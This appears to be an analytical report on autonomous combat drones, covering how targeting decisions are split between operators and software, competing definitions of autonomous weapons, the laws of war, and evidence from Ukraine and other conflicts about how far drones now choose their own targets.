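# Autonomous combat drones and the handing over of hard moral decisions to machines

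## Which decisions can a combat drone take over from its operator?

A combat drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. For most of the history of combat drones, a person at a screen has steered the aircraft, picked the target and released the weapon. Software can now do each of these tasks. In some models it can do all three, and armies already use such models in combat.

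An attack involves many decisions, and people can keep some while a machine takes others. The operator launches, steers or supervises the drone, and the commander orders or authorises its use. Engineers and staff officers also make many decisions long before launch, when they specify what the software should treat as a target.

### Kinds of combat drone

A person flies a remotely piloted drone over a radio or satellite link and makes every decision about using force. With the American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, a pilot and a sensor operator sit in a ground station, watch the aircraft's camera feeds and fire its missiles. Software may keep the aircraft level or draw boxes around vehicles, but the crew still decides whether to fire. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because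 it uses AI to navigate or analyse intelligence, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026).

A drone's radio link to its operator can fail, and enemies can jam it. One remedy is terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone through the last stretch of its flight, usually to a target that a person has marked. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Switchblade 600, made by the American company AeroVironment. Earlier versions could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the connection, but operators flew most of the mission and handed over control only for the final dive.

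A loitering munition circles over an area until a target turns up, then dives into it and explodes. Loitering munitions vary in autonomy, and the Israeli Harpy needs far less from its crew than the Switchblade does. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the crew can launch a Harpy without knowing where any target is. The drone orbits, picks up radar emissions and compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures. It dives on a match, or breaks off if the radar goes quiet. Harpy could already do this in the early 1990s, long before the current wave of AI.

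An autonomous drone is one that, once activated, can select and attack a target without further action by a person. Harpy arguably qualifies, though only for one narrow class of object. The Russian V2U, deployed in February 2025, is a newer and more general case, if Ukrainian intelligence is right about it. It reportedly detects, selects and attacks targets with no operator involved, even where jamming has cut the radio. Such claims are hard to check. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information often leaves unclear how much a person was involved in a given attack. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes that.

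### One attack, step by step

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a mobile rocket launcher that has been firing from woods near a village.

The first step is to search for a target. The operator of a piloted drone does this by pointing the camera. Without a pilot, software flies the drone in a search pattern, within an area and a time limit set by people. The next step is to detect something that stands out from the background, such as a warm engine, a radar pulse or a straight edge among the trees. Either a person or software can do this.

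The next decision is what the object is. A person can study the picture, or software can compare it with a target profile, a stored description of how a target such as a rocket launcher looks, and report a match once its confidence passes a threshold. The Israeli SPICE-250, a guided glide bomb rather than a drone, uses this method. Its software learns the features of target types before the strike and looks for them in the image from its seeker. Sari notes that the method uses visible features as a proxy for the legally relevant facts. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether a particular shape is a launcher or, in his example, an ice-cream van.

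Someone or something must then choose which vehicle to attack and when. An operator does this by marking the vehicle on a screen. In an autonomous drone, the software chooses after launch, and the person who activated the weapon may not know what it will hit, or when or where. Even so, people have already made part of the choice. In NATO's targeting procedure, political guidance first determines which sets of targets staff may consider, and staff then find, describe, check, validate and rank candidates before anyone attacks. Sari concludes that no weapon, however autonomous, takes over identification or selection entirely. People choose the category of target, build the profile and set the threshold before the software selects the particular object to hit.

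The likely civilian harm depends on the target and its surroundings. An operator who sees a farmhouse beside a launcher can wait, attack from another direction or call off the strike. Software might estimate the blast radius and count the human figures inside it, but judging whether the expected deaths are too many is a different sort of task. If the drone cannot make that judgement, it falls to the person who activated the weapon, who had to make it before knowing where the launcher would be.

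The strike is the simplest step, in which a person pulls a trigger or software issues a command. An operator with a working link can still call the drone off until impact. Once the link is gone, only rules already on board can stop the attack, and they respond only to what the sensors detect. Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, breaks off when the radar falls silent, but its seeker cannot detect a bus pulling up beside the antenna.

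### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers, lawyers and journalists commonly describe the operator's role by its relation to the decision "loop". An operator in the loop must approve each attack. An operator on the loop watches and can veto an attack. An operator out of the loop has no part in the attack after launch.

| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and detect | Person or software | Software, while a person watches | Software, inside limits people set |
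| Identify | Software may propose; a person confirms | Software; a person may object | Software, against a profile people wrote |
| Choose | Person | Software, subject to veto | Software |
| Judge civilian harm | Person, for this target | Person, if time allows | People in advance, for any target the drone might find |
| Strike | Only after approval | Unless a person vetoes | Without asking |
| Abort | Person, while the link holds | Person, while the link holds | Built-in rules only |

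These are not agreed legal classes, as Outlook India notes, and a single flight can cross from one column to another. A Switchblade operator is in the loop until the target is marked and the link drops, and the drone flies its remaining seconds with nobody in the loop. The same aircraft can also belong in different columns on different days. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts that person in the loop. The two arrangements differ only in operating procedure.

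The arrangement in the middle column is also the least stable. A veto is useful only if the operator has a link, a usable picture and enough time to think, and an operator whose drone is closing on a moving vehicle may have none of these. American planners nevertheless expect to move towards this arrangement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor.

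### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The best-known definition comes from Pentagon Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 version defines a weapon system as autonomous if it, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The full wording, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with a person on the loop can still count as autonomous. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2012 version's "human operator" had become just "operator". The change makes little difference because the directive defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by AWS*. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it calls for commanders and operators to be able to exercise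 "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it does not define. In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

The same directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only single targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The word "group" makes this limit unclear. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then look for them one at a time.

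States have not agreed on a binding definition of an autonomous weapon. They have debated one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. One dispute was over whether the definition should cover weapons that "select and engage" targets or only those that "identify, select and engage" them. Under the longer wording, a government could have a person perform a token share of one of the three functions and declare the weapon outside the definition.

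In September 2026 the treaty's parties agreed on a text that characterises such weapons. The text is non-binding, and campaigners said that states had diluted it in the final hours, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In an unofficial UN transcript of the last day, the chair of the talks called the characterisation a "working characterization" and recorded two understandings of it. The first is that a group of targets counts as specific only if the people behind the attack determined it themselves, so a swarm told to find any tank in the area would be autonomous. The second is that a system is judged by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. By the second understanding, an Altius would seem to count as autonomous even while a person approves every strike. Just Security instead considers a weapon autonomous only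 if its users also choose to let it act alone. A conference in November 2026 gave the parties two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The laws of war already apply to all of these weapons, and they impose three duties on an attacker. Distinction means directing attacks only at military targets, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker, before and during the attack, to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to pick, among targets of similar military value, the one that endangers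 civilians least.

Distinction is largely a matter of recognition. Some cases are hard, because a civilian who takes up arms loses protection while fighting and a soldier who surrenders gains it, but there is usually a fact to get right or wrong. Proportionality also requires a value judgement. If four people live in the farmhouse beside the launcher, a good sensor could count them. Whether four deaths are excessive depends on how many rockets the launcher will fire and at whom, and on how much those four lives weigh against the lives the strike may save. Two conscientious officers with identical facts can disagree about this, and a sharper camera would not settle it. The duty to take "feasible" precautions requires a similar judgement about how much risk and delay an army should accept to protect civilians. Waiting an hour might spare the family, or it might let the launcher get away. Sending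 a patrol to look would make the identification surer but might get soldiers killed.

The ICRC holds that only humans can make legal determinations. If a drone chooses its target after launch, its user must therefore be satisfied, at activation, that every strike it could make will be lawful, across the whole area and period of its use. This is why the ICRC wants tight limits on both. Sari, who sets out this position in order to dispute it, replies that the duty to verify applies to a specific object, and at activation there is no specific object yet. In Sari's view, the machine must do some of the verifying, or no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not draw.

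Sari seems right about verification, since something on board a Harpy checks the emitter and nobody else can. On proportionality, the two positions are closer than they sound. Sari accepts the widely held view that current systems can't make such value-laden judgements, which leaves two of the three options he lists. The drone can hand control back to a person, which loses the speed that made autonomy attractive, or it can break off whenever civilians or civilian property are at risk, which near a village would be most of the time. The ICRC's approach of judging proportionality in advance works where the answer is the same whatever the drone finds, such as over an empty stretch of desert, but works badly in the woods beside the farmhouse.

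### A ladder of difficulty

This report arranges the decisions in an attack on a rough ladder to make its argument easier to follow. The ladder is not an established scale, and no army or court uses it.

1. Steering: keeping the drone on course and out of the trees. Success is measurable and the moral content is slight.
2. Identifying a tank. The answer is a fact, though a wrong answer can kill a family in a tractor.
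3. Recognising a surrender. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, but people do so with raised hands, a dropped rifle or a white shirt, sometimes while wounded. The observer has to read an intention from behaviour.
4. Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. All the facts together do not yield the answer.
5. Deciding whether to use force at all. At the top this is a question for governments. It also has a small version in every attack, because the law permits a soldier to fire on an enemy combatant and does not oblige him to. He can let the man walk past.

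Difficulty here means moral difficulty, and a mistake in a harder decision does not necessarily do more harm. The rungs are also not fully separate. When an army lets software recognize and choose the target, which is a second-rung decision, the software also determines where and when the explosion happens, and therefore who is nearby. Unless the drone stays out of populated areas or breaks off when people appear, the army has handed over a fourth-rung decision as well.

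### Formal and de facto delegation

Formal delegation means that an order, a doctrine or the weapon's design assigns a decision to the machine. Harpy is an example because its makers built it to choose which emitter to attack. De facto delegation means that a person officially makes the decision but in practice accepts whatever the machine proposes. An operator who approves every target the software marks, after two seconds on each, has handed over the choice despite being in the loop by every definition above.

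Formal delegation shows up in manuals and specifications. Detecting informal delegation requires watching how often operators refuse a proposal, how long they look at it, and whether they see anything the software did not select for them. Official assurances seldom cover this. When Bloomberg asked about the new targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official answered that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That answer describes who formally holds the decision, and it would be just as true if the operator had not turned down a target in months.

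## How much do drones decide in today's wars?

A pilot steers most combat drones all the way to the target. In most of the attacks with AI-guided drones documented by late 2026, a person picked the target and software steered the drone over the last few hundred metres. On a few Russian drones, the software has apparently also picked the object to hit, and Ukraine says it is testing drones that do the same.

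Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. It consists of wreckage, manufacturers' demonstrations, interviews with pilots and ministry announcements. It needs to be read with some care because Ukrainian intelligence usually examines Russian wreckage before anyone else, manufacturers have products to sell, and ministries choose which figures to publish.

### Jamming and terminal guidance

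Both armies rely heavily on FPV (first-person-view) drones, small multi-rotor aircraft that carry explosives. The pilot watches live video from a camera in the nose and flies the drone into the target. This takes two radio links, one for the pilot's commands and one for the video. A jammer drowns out these signals with radio noise on the same frequencies, so the pilot loses the video, control of the drone, or both.

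The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes two Russian jamming methods in its early 2025 paper *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and larger installations cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also accidentally disable Ukrainian drones. Even without jamming, hills and buildings can block the signal, and the video can reach the pilot two to three seconds late. In that time, a truck travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

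Terminal guidance gets around a portable jammer because the drone no longer needs its radio link by the time it comes within the jammer's range. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flew it towards an old car an employee was driving along a dirt road. The pilot selected the car, saw a red flash confirming the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone then chased the car by itself. Its software can take over for the last 500 metres, well before the drone comes within range of a jammer that reaches 300 metres.

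After the lock, one algorithm follows the marked object through the video while another controls the flight. A neural network, a program trained on example images, keeps redrawing the object's outline as the view changes. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module, a camera and a small computer board with the software on it, costs about $50 to $100.

If the link is down after the drone locks onto a target, nobody can call off the attack. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. Another Ukrainian module, ZIR, locks on from 1 kilometre away and can operate on its own for up to 3 kilometres. Flying that far at the same speed takes almost two minutes, long enough for a vehicle to drive into a village.

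Terminal guidance is less useful against jammers spread along the front line, because they can cut the link before the pilot has found a target to mark. The VGI-9, one of the most widely used modules, has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone. The pilot then regains the picture and looks for a target.

A drone's lock on its target can fail. Russia's Lancet-3, a loitering munition, got machine vision in 2023. Footage from January 2024 shows one locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst, explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that such software compares camera images with stored examples and steers towards a match. It does not understand the situation as an operator does.

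A simpler remedy for jamming is to trail a fibre-optic cable behind the drone. With no radio signal to jam, the pilot keeps a clear picture and full control. Both armies turned to cabled drones in 2024 and early 2025, when machine vision was disappointing them. Because the pilot of a cabled drone still makes every decision, jamming alone does not force an army to hand decisions to software.

### How much more often do guided drones hit?

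According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The figures come from dozens of interviews, not from a trial in which guided and unguided drones attacked the same targets under the same jamming. CSIS interviewed Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of which sell the navigation modules.

Other figures in the paper suggest a smaller gain for skilled pilots. Front-line operators put the success rate of most FPV missions at 10 to 15 percent, but said that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. If guidance brings everyone to 70 or 80 percent, it multiplies a skilled pilot's rate by 1.4 to 2.7. The paper puts the overall gain at three to four times, although its ranges allow 3.5 to 8.

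"Success" is also loosely defined. Operators expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable impact radius", so it will probably hit the tank but may miss the weak spot that would destroy it. The 70 to 80 percent figure may also exclude drones that jamming stopped before the pilot could lock on, in which case the rate for all launches is lower.

In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, tested whether drones could guide themselves to moving ground targets. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. The target was a lightly armoured vehicle, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold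 This Year, MoD Says*. Companies had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven companies passed, and the organisers recommended their modules for purchase.

The test shows that several firms can do this, but it doesn't give a reliable hit rate. Seven companies had three attempts each, so there were at most 21 flights, and a module that hits only half the time has an even chance of passing. The published conditions don't include jamming or decoys, two of the main reasons drones miss in combat.

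### Has the AI revolution arrived since June 2025?

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published in June 2025 by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones "at scale". It cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years and still called it "raw". He said that drones lost moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

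Fifteen months later, drones from six manufacturers hit a moving vehicle on a test range after locking on from more than 500 metres. A test range is easier than a battlefield, but the drones succeeded at the task the manufacturer had described as a weakness.

Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1 say that AI-guided strikes increased tenfold during 2026. The ministry says that more than 70 types of AI and machine-vision systems for striking targets are in service, and that over 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones. NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units fly the Lupynis.

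The tenfold figure is hard to interpret because the reports give no starting number. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. If AI-guided drones made up the same share of strikes at the start of 2026, a tenfold rise would bring them to about 5 percent. This is only an illustration, because the half-percent figure is based on purchases rather than strikes and the share may have changed in 2025. A share of 5 percent would fit the view of weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe, who writes in *Lethal algorithms*, a September 2026 commentary, that reliable numbers do not exist but that semi-autonomous drones seem to be a small percentage of the millions both sides have used.

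The institute's finding is therefore out of date for terminal guidance, which dozens of units now use routinely, but it still holds for drones that choose their own targets. The institute made a similar distinction, classing locking on to a target as machine learning and keeping the term "AI" for drones that identify and select targets independently. Kasapoglu's *Ukraine's Drone War*, a 2026 report for the Hudson Institute, describes a battle at "machine speed", but it counts human command as part of the system that reached this speed. A person can still choose every target in a faster chain of command.

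### Drones that choose what to hit

The best-known candidate is Russia's V2U. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert described Russian drones, probably V2Us, with a 3-kilogram warhead, a high-resolution camera, a laser rangefinder and an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer made for robots. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the drones navigated by comparing the terrain with stored images and reportedly needed no operator's approval to strike. This matches Ukrainian intelligence's description of the V2U. McAuliffe adds that V2Us from late 2025 had no external communications hardware.

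Investigators need a drone's software to show that it selects its own targets. A drone without a radio has no operator once it is in the air, but it could be flying to a point that people entered before launch. A drone with a camera may be using it only to navigate. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study from November 2026 by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, points out that American Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated by matching images of the ground in the 1980s.

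On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniyas in the wreckage had video cameras and Jetson modules, but no antennas for contacting an operator. The module in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts say it held images of the terrain along the route and code showing which objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

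They concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, where its software would look for a suitable target, such as a propane tank. Parts of this account rely on statements by Ukrainian officials. The reporters photographed modules from two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone used in the fatal attack. Nvidia confirmed that the computer in the photographs was its product, but this does not establish what software it was running.

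Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). People chose to attack a gas station in a city, but the article says the drone failed to get around a building and blew up before it reached the tanks. So the three people died because the software made a steering error, not because it mistook them for a target.

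Commentators disagree about what to call this drone. Ruberry's (2026) headline is *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, while McAuliffe speaks of "partial autonomy" because operators had picked the general target area. The Pentagon's definition supports Ruberry's label, since the software was to select the final object without further human action. The classification is less clear under the understanding that the chair recorded at the Geneva talks in September 2026, because one could argue that people had already determined a specific group of targets, the tanks at a particular gas station.

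It is also unclear how many such drones Russia flies. Three days before the deaths, Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, reported a claim by the Ukrainian commentator known as "Flash" that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas en masse in Zaporizhzhia. But Ukrainian officials described tests under way since May. Several of the drones failed to detonate, which suggests that Russia was still testing the weapon, on an inhabited city.

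Other Russian weapons contain parts of the same technology. Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson module in a new cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Some Geran drones, which Russia developed from Iran's Shahed-136, have seekers that steer the last part of the flight after people have selected the target. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN treat it as established that Russia's arsenal includes weapons that lock on to a target and keep going after the link fails. They attribute to Ukrainian intelligence the further claim that some drones and missiles search for and choose their own targets.

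Ukraine has made similar claims about its own drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets on their own. McAuliffe notes that the drone he described is not in mass production. She is more doubtful about reports of autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut, since people had apparently programmed them in advance. In May 2025 Fedorov announced a "mother drone" that could carry two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and find and strike targets by itself. Three days earlier, the start-up behind the GOGOL-M, a mothership with the same range and load, had reported the drone's first autonomous missions. The Institute for the Study of War said it was unclear how autonomous such motherships really were.

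These statements fit poorly with what others in Ukraine say. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that drones might make their own decisions about targets "some years in the future", three months after Fedorov had described tests of this. Frontliner's *AI soldier* says humans still have the final say on strikes, and the defence ministry says a person makes the decision on use. If "use" means launching the drone, the ministry's statement would also be true of a Crimean test drone. An expert told UNN that operators would remain necessary, but the operator he described guides the drone to the right area, and if contact is then lost, the drone searches for the target and identifies it alone.

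President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, but the evidence from 2026 shows only scattered trials.

### Swarms and interceptors

Drones flying together form a true swarm only if they exchange information, divide the targets among themselves and adapt as a group. In early 2025, CSIS found only small experiments with this. The Russian drones that the Ukrainian expert described in May 2025 flew in groups of two to six and had wings of different colours, apparently so that each could recognise the others by camera. That would be a crude form of coordination, but one that works under jamming.

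The largest coordinated drone attacks have used many pilots. When Ukraine struck Russian airfields on 1 June 2025, each of its 117 drones had a skilled operator, according to Euromaidan Press' *Drones rack up 70% of troop losses in the Ukraine war*. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, all controlled remotely by people. The commander of a Ukrainian drone unit, cited in the US Army War College's online journal War Room, foresees swarms that carry out missions autonomously, but nobody has documented one in Ukraine.

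Interceptor drones, which ram or blow up other drones in the air, already use terminal guidance. Ukraine flies them against Russia's Shahed-type drones. РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reports that an operator locks on to the incoming aircraft and the interceptor then homes in by itself, which helps against bad weather, jamming and pilot error. The company The Fourth Law wants to go further, with sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench, scan the sky and take off on their own when an enemy FPV approaches. These drones were the last stage of the company's five-stage plan when CSIS interviewed it.

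The choice of target is easiest to hand over to a machine when the task is intercepting attack drones. These drones have no crew, few civilian objects look like them in flight, and hesitating may kill the people they are attacking. The main danger to civilians comes from wreckage falling on a town, which a human operator would also struggle to control.

### Libya, the Middle East and Sudan

The evidence from other wars is much thinner. The 2021 UN report on Libya, which started the debate about the Kargu-2, devotes only a few lines to the drone. It says that either piloted combat drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down the retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The report does not identify a single strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, name anyone it killed, or explain how the UN knew whether an operator was in control. It documents that a drone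 that may have been able to attack on its own was present in Libya, but it does not establish the widely repeated story that a machine hunted down a human being there.

In Gaza in May 2021, the Israeli army used what the press called the first AI drone swarm in combat. According to published accounts, the drones helped soldiers search for rocket launchers and fighters, but the accounts do not establish that the swarm chose its own targets. The basic version of the Shahed-136, which Iran and its allies have used across the region, flies without an operator to coordinates that people enter before launch, so it does not choose what to attack. The software that has drawn the most attention in Gaza and Iran takes over a different task, recommending targets to people.

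Drones can kill many civilians without any autonomy, as the war in Sudan shows. Both the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces it is fighting have used drones heavily since the war began in 2023. The larger models identified there include the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 and the Iranian Mohajer-6, which crews fly by remote control. In September 2025, a drone strike on a mosque in the besieged city of El Fasher killed around 70 people. Nothing published about that attack suggests that software chose the mosque.

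### American swarms and robotic wingmen

The Pentagon announced its Replicator programme in August 2023, aiming to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years. It had hundreds by the deadline. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already shown in a 2021 exercise that one person could direct a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground robots. Checking every machine's camera once an hour would leave that person about half a minute for each. Swarm operators therefore set tasks for the group, and the software assigns each machine its part.

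The US Air Force is also developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Two prototypes, built by General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in August and October 2025. The pilot of the crewed aircraft is meant to assign a task, such as scouting ahead or carrying extra missiles, while software flies the drone. The Air Force says that a person will authorise any use of weapons. An enemy will try to jam the link between pilot and drone, as in Ukraine, so it matters a lot what the drone is allowed to do when the link drops.

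### Which decisions people still make

The table places these systems on the ladder of moral difficulty, from steering up to the decision to use force.

| System | Highest rung the software reaches | What people decide | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayraktar TB2, ordinary FPV drones | Parts of steering | Everything else | Strong |
| Lupynis, VGI-9, Ukrainian interceptors | Steering, in the final approach | Which object to hit, and when | Strong on how they work; hit rates come from interviews |
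| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Steering | Weapons use, by the Air Force's account | Test flights |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | Identifying and choosing an object at a given site | The site and the types of object | Ukrainian examination of wreckage and code |
| V2U | Identifying and choosing | The area and the types of target | Ukrainian reports, with hardware that fits them |
| Ukrainian test drones in Crimea | Identifying and choosing | Not public | A former minister's statement |
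| Kargu-2 in Libya | Possibly identifying and choosing | Not known | Disputed |

Software does most of the steering in newer drones, with some surprising exceptions. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone reportedly accounts for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It flies parts of its very long route by itself, but an operator mostly controls the final approach by hand. Before each mission, the operator gets a 15-to-20-page plan from analysts he has never met.

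People still identify and choose the target in most documented attacks. The exceptions are recent and mostly Russian, and Ukraine is testing its own.

None of these systems is known to recognise a surrender. ZIR's software can label "infantry" and "civilian automobiles", but the "infantry" label does not distinguish a soldier with his hands up from one who is fighting. Russian soldiers have surrendered on a battlefield where they saw only drones. A pilot watching through the camera can notice a man waving a white cloth and turn the drone away, but a module that has locked on to the man will keep tracking his outline.

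No manufacturer or ministry in these sources claims that a drone weighs civilian deaths against military advantage. A pilot who marks a truck can look at what stands next to it. The people who launch a V2U cannot see what is next to its target, but those who programmed the Zaporizhzhia drone knew they were sending it to a gas station in a city. That choice put civilians at risk whichever tank the software picked.

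People also still decide whether to attack at all, at least in the sense that someone launches every drone. But the V2U removes the pilot's chance to see a particular man through the camera and let him go.

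## Why does the machine's share of the decision grow?

Jamming is one reason to let software steer a drone, but a fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming and leaves the pilot in charge. Armies also delegate for reasons a cable doesn't address. Some attacks unfold faster than people can react, trained operators are scarce, drones outnumber the people who could fly them, and each side fears that the other will delegate first. These pressures mostly shift lower-level tasks, steering and identifying, to the machine. Several also take away the time a person would need to weigh civilian deaths, though none creates a demand for software to do it.

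### Speed

Speed matters most in air defence. According to the Ukrainian news magazine Focus, Ukraine has to prepare for attack drones that fly at 750 km/h. At that speed a drone covers 3 kilometres in about 14 seconds, during which a person would have to notice it, judge it hostile and launch an interceptor. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* (2026) describes a module from The Fourth Law that detects a Shahed at twice the range of the human eye and shows the pilot where to fly. The company's Maksym Savanevskyi predicts that Ukrainian firms will field automatic Shahed-killers by the end of 2026.

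Such a system would take over identification (the second rung) and the choice of when to strike. Decisions on the harder rungs rarely arise when the target has no crew.

Speed is a weaker reason to delegate attacks on ground targets to a machine. The attacker usually chooses when to strike, and a drone that has flown for 25 minutes to reach a dugout can often wait another minute while a person checks the image. Exceptions include a rocket launcher that will drive off as soon as it has fired.

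### Too few people

Ukraine cannot match Russia's troop numbers, and the Hudson Institute describes robots, AI and data as Ukraine's way of making up the difference. Lasar's Group, for example, is a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones to targets that can be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site. The flight takes more than 25 minutes each way, so a pilot with one bomber spends most of the time flying it there and back. The unit now uses route-planning software to give one pilot up to five bombers, and the pilot connects to each for a few minutes to line up the strike.

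Cargo drones work in a similar way. *Multi-drone control* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes that keep the drones apart, and the operator flies by hand only in the final minutes. The ministry says this doubled one battalion's deliveries within a month, but it doesn't publish the totals. Some of the demand comes from soldiers. Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone maker Frontline Robotics says they ask how one person could control several machines.

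NATO armies expect the same shortage. *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary by Richard Drake for the London defence think tank RUSI, puts training at three to four weeks per operator. That is manageable for a few drones but much harder for thousands, especially when new software and tactics keep requiring more training. Drake wants operators to set tasks such as "orbit and search this area" and authorise attacks, while software flies the drones.

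So far, this pressure has mainly shifted steering to machines. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer also takes over part of the third step of an attack, choosing. In a typical mission, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder, a person marks the area to attack, and the drones coordinate to determine which one strikes and when. Swarmer's founder told Defense One (2025) that the software cuts the crew for a mission from nine people to three.

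It is unclear how common this is. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor cites an officer whose unit had used the software in over 100 operations, usually with three drones. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* says that nobody has used swarms in Ukraine on a meaningful scale, and that current technology is better described as one operator with several platforms. Swarmer says it aims to replace all drone operators, but Kryzhanivska's *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (2026) found nobody willing to predict when.

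Automation doesn't always save labour. Yevhen Lesin, of a Ukrainian drone brigade, told reporters that launching interceptors automatically from ground robots takes more people.

### How many drones can one person run?

Researchers who study robot supervision call this number the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person must then attend to it before it can work alone again.

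Each drone therefore goes through a cycle. The operator attends to it for the interaction time, and then it flies alone for the neglect time, which the operator can spend on other drones. Dividing the length of the cycle by the time each drone needs gives the number of drones:

drones per operator = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The "+ 1" is the drone that the operator is dealing with at the moment.

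Suppose a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of an operator's attention. The formula gives 60/20 + 1 = 4 drones per operator, because four turns of 20 seconds fill the 80-second cycle.

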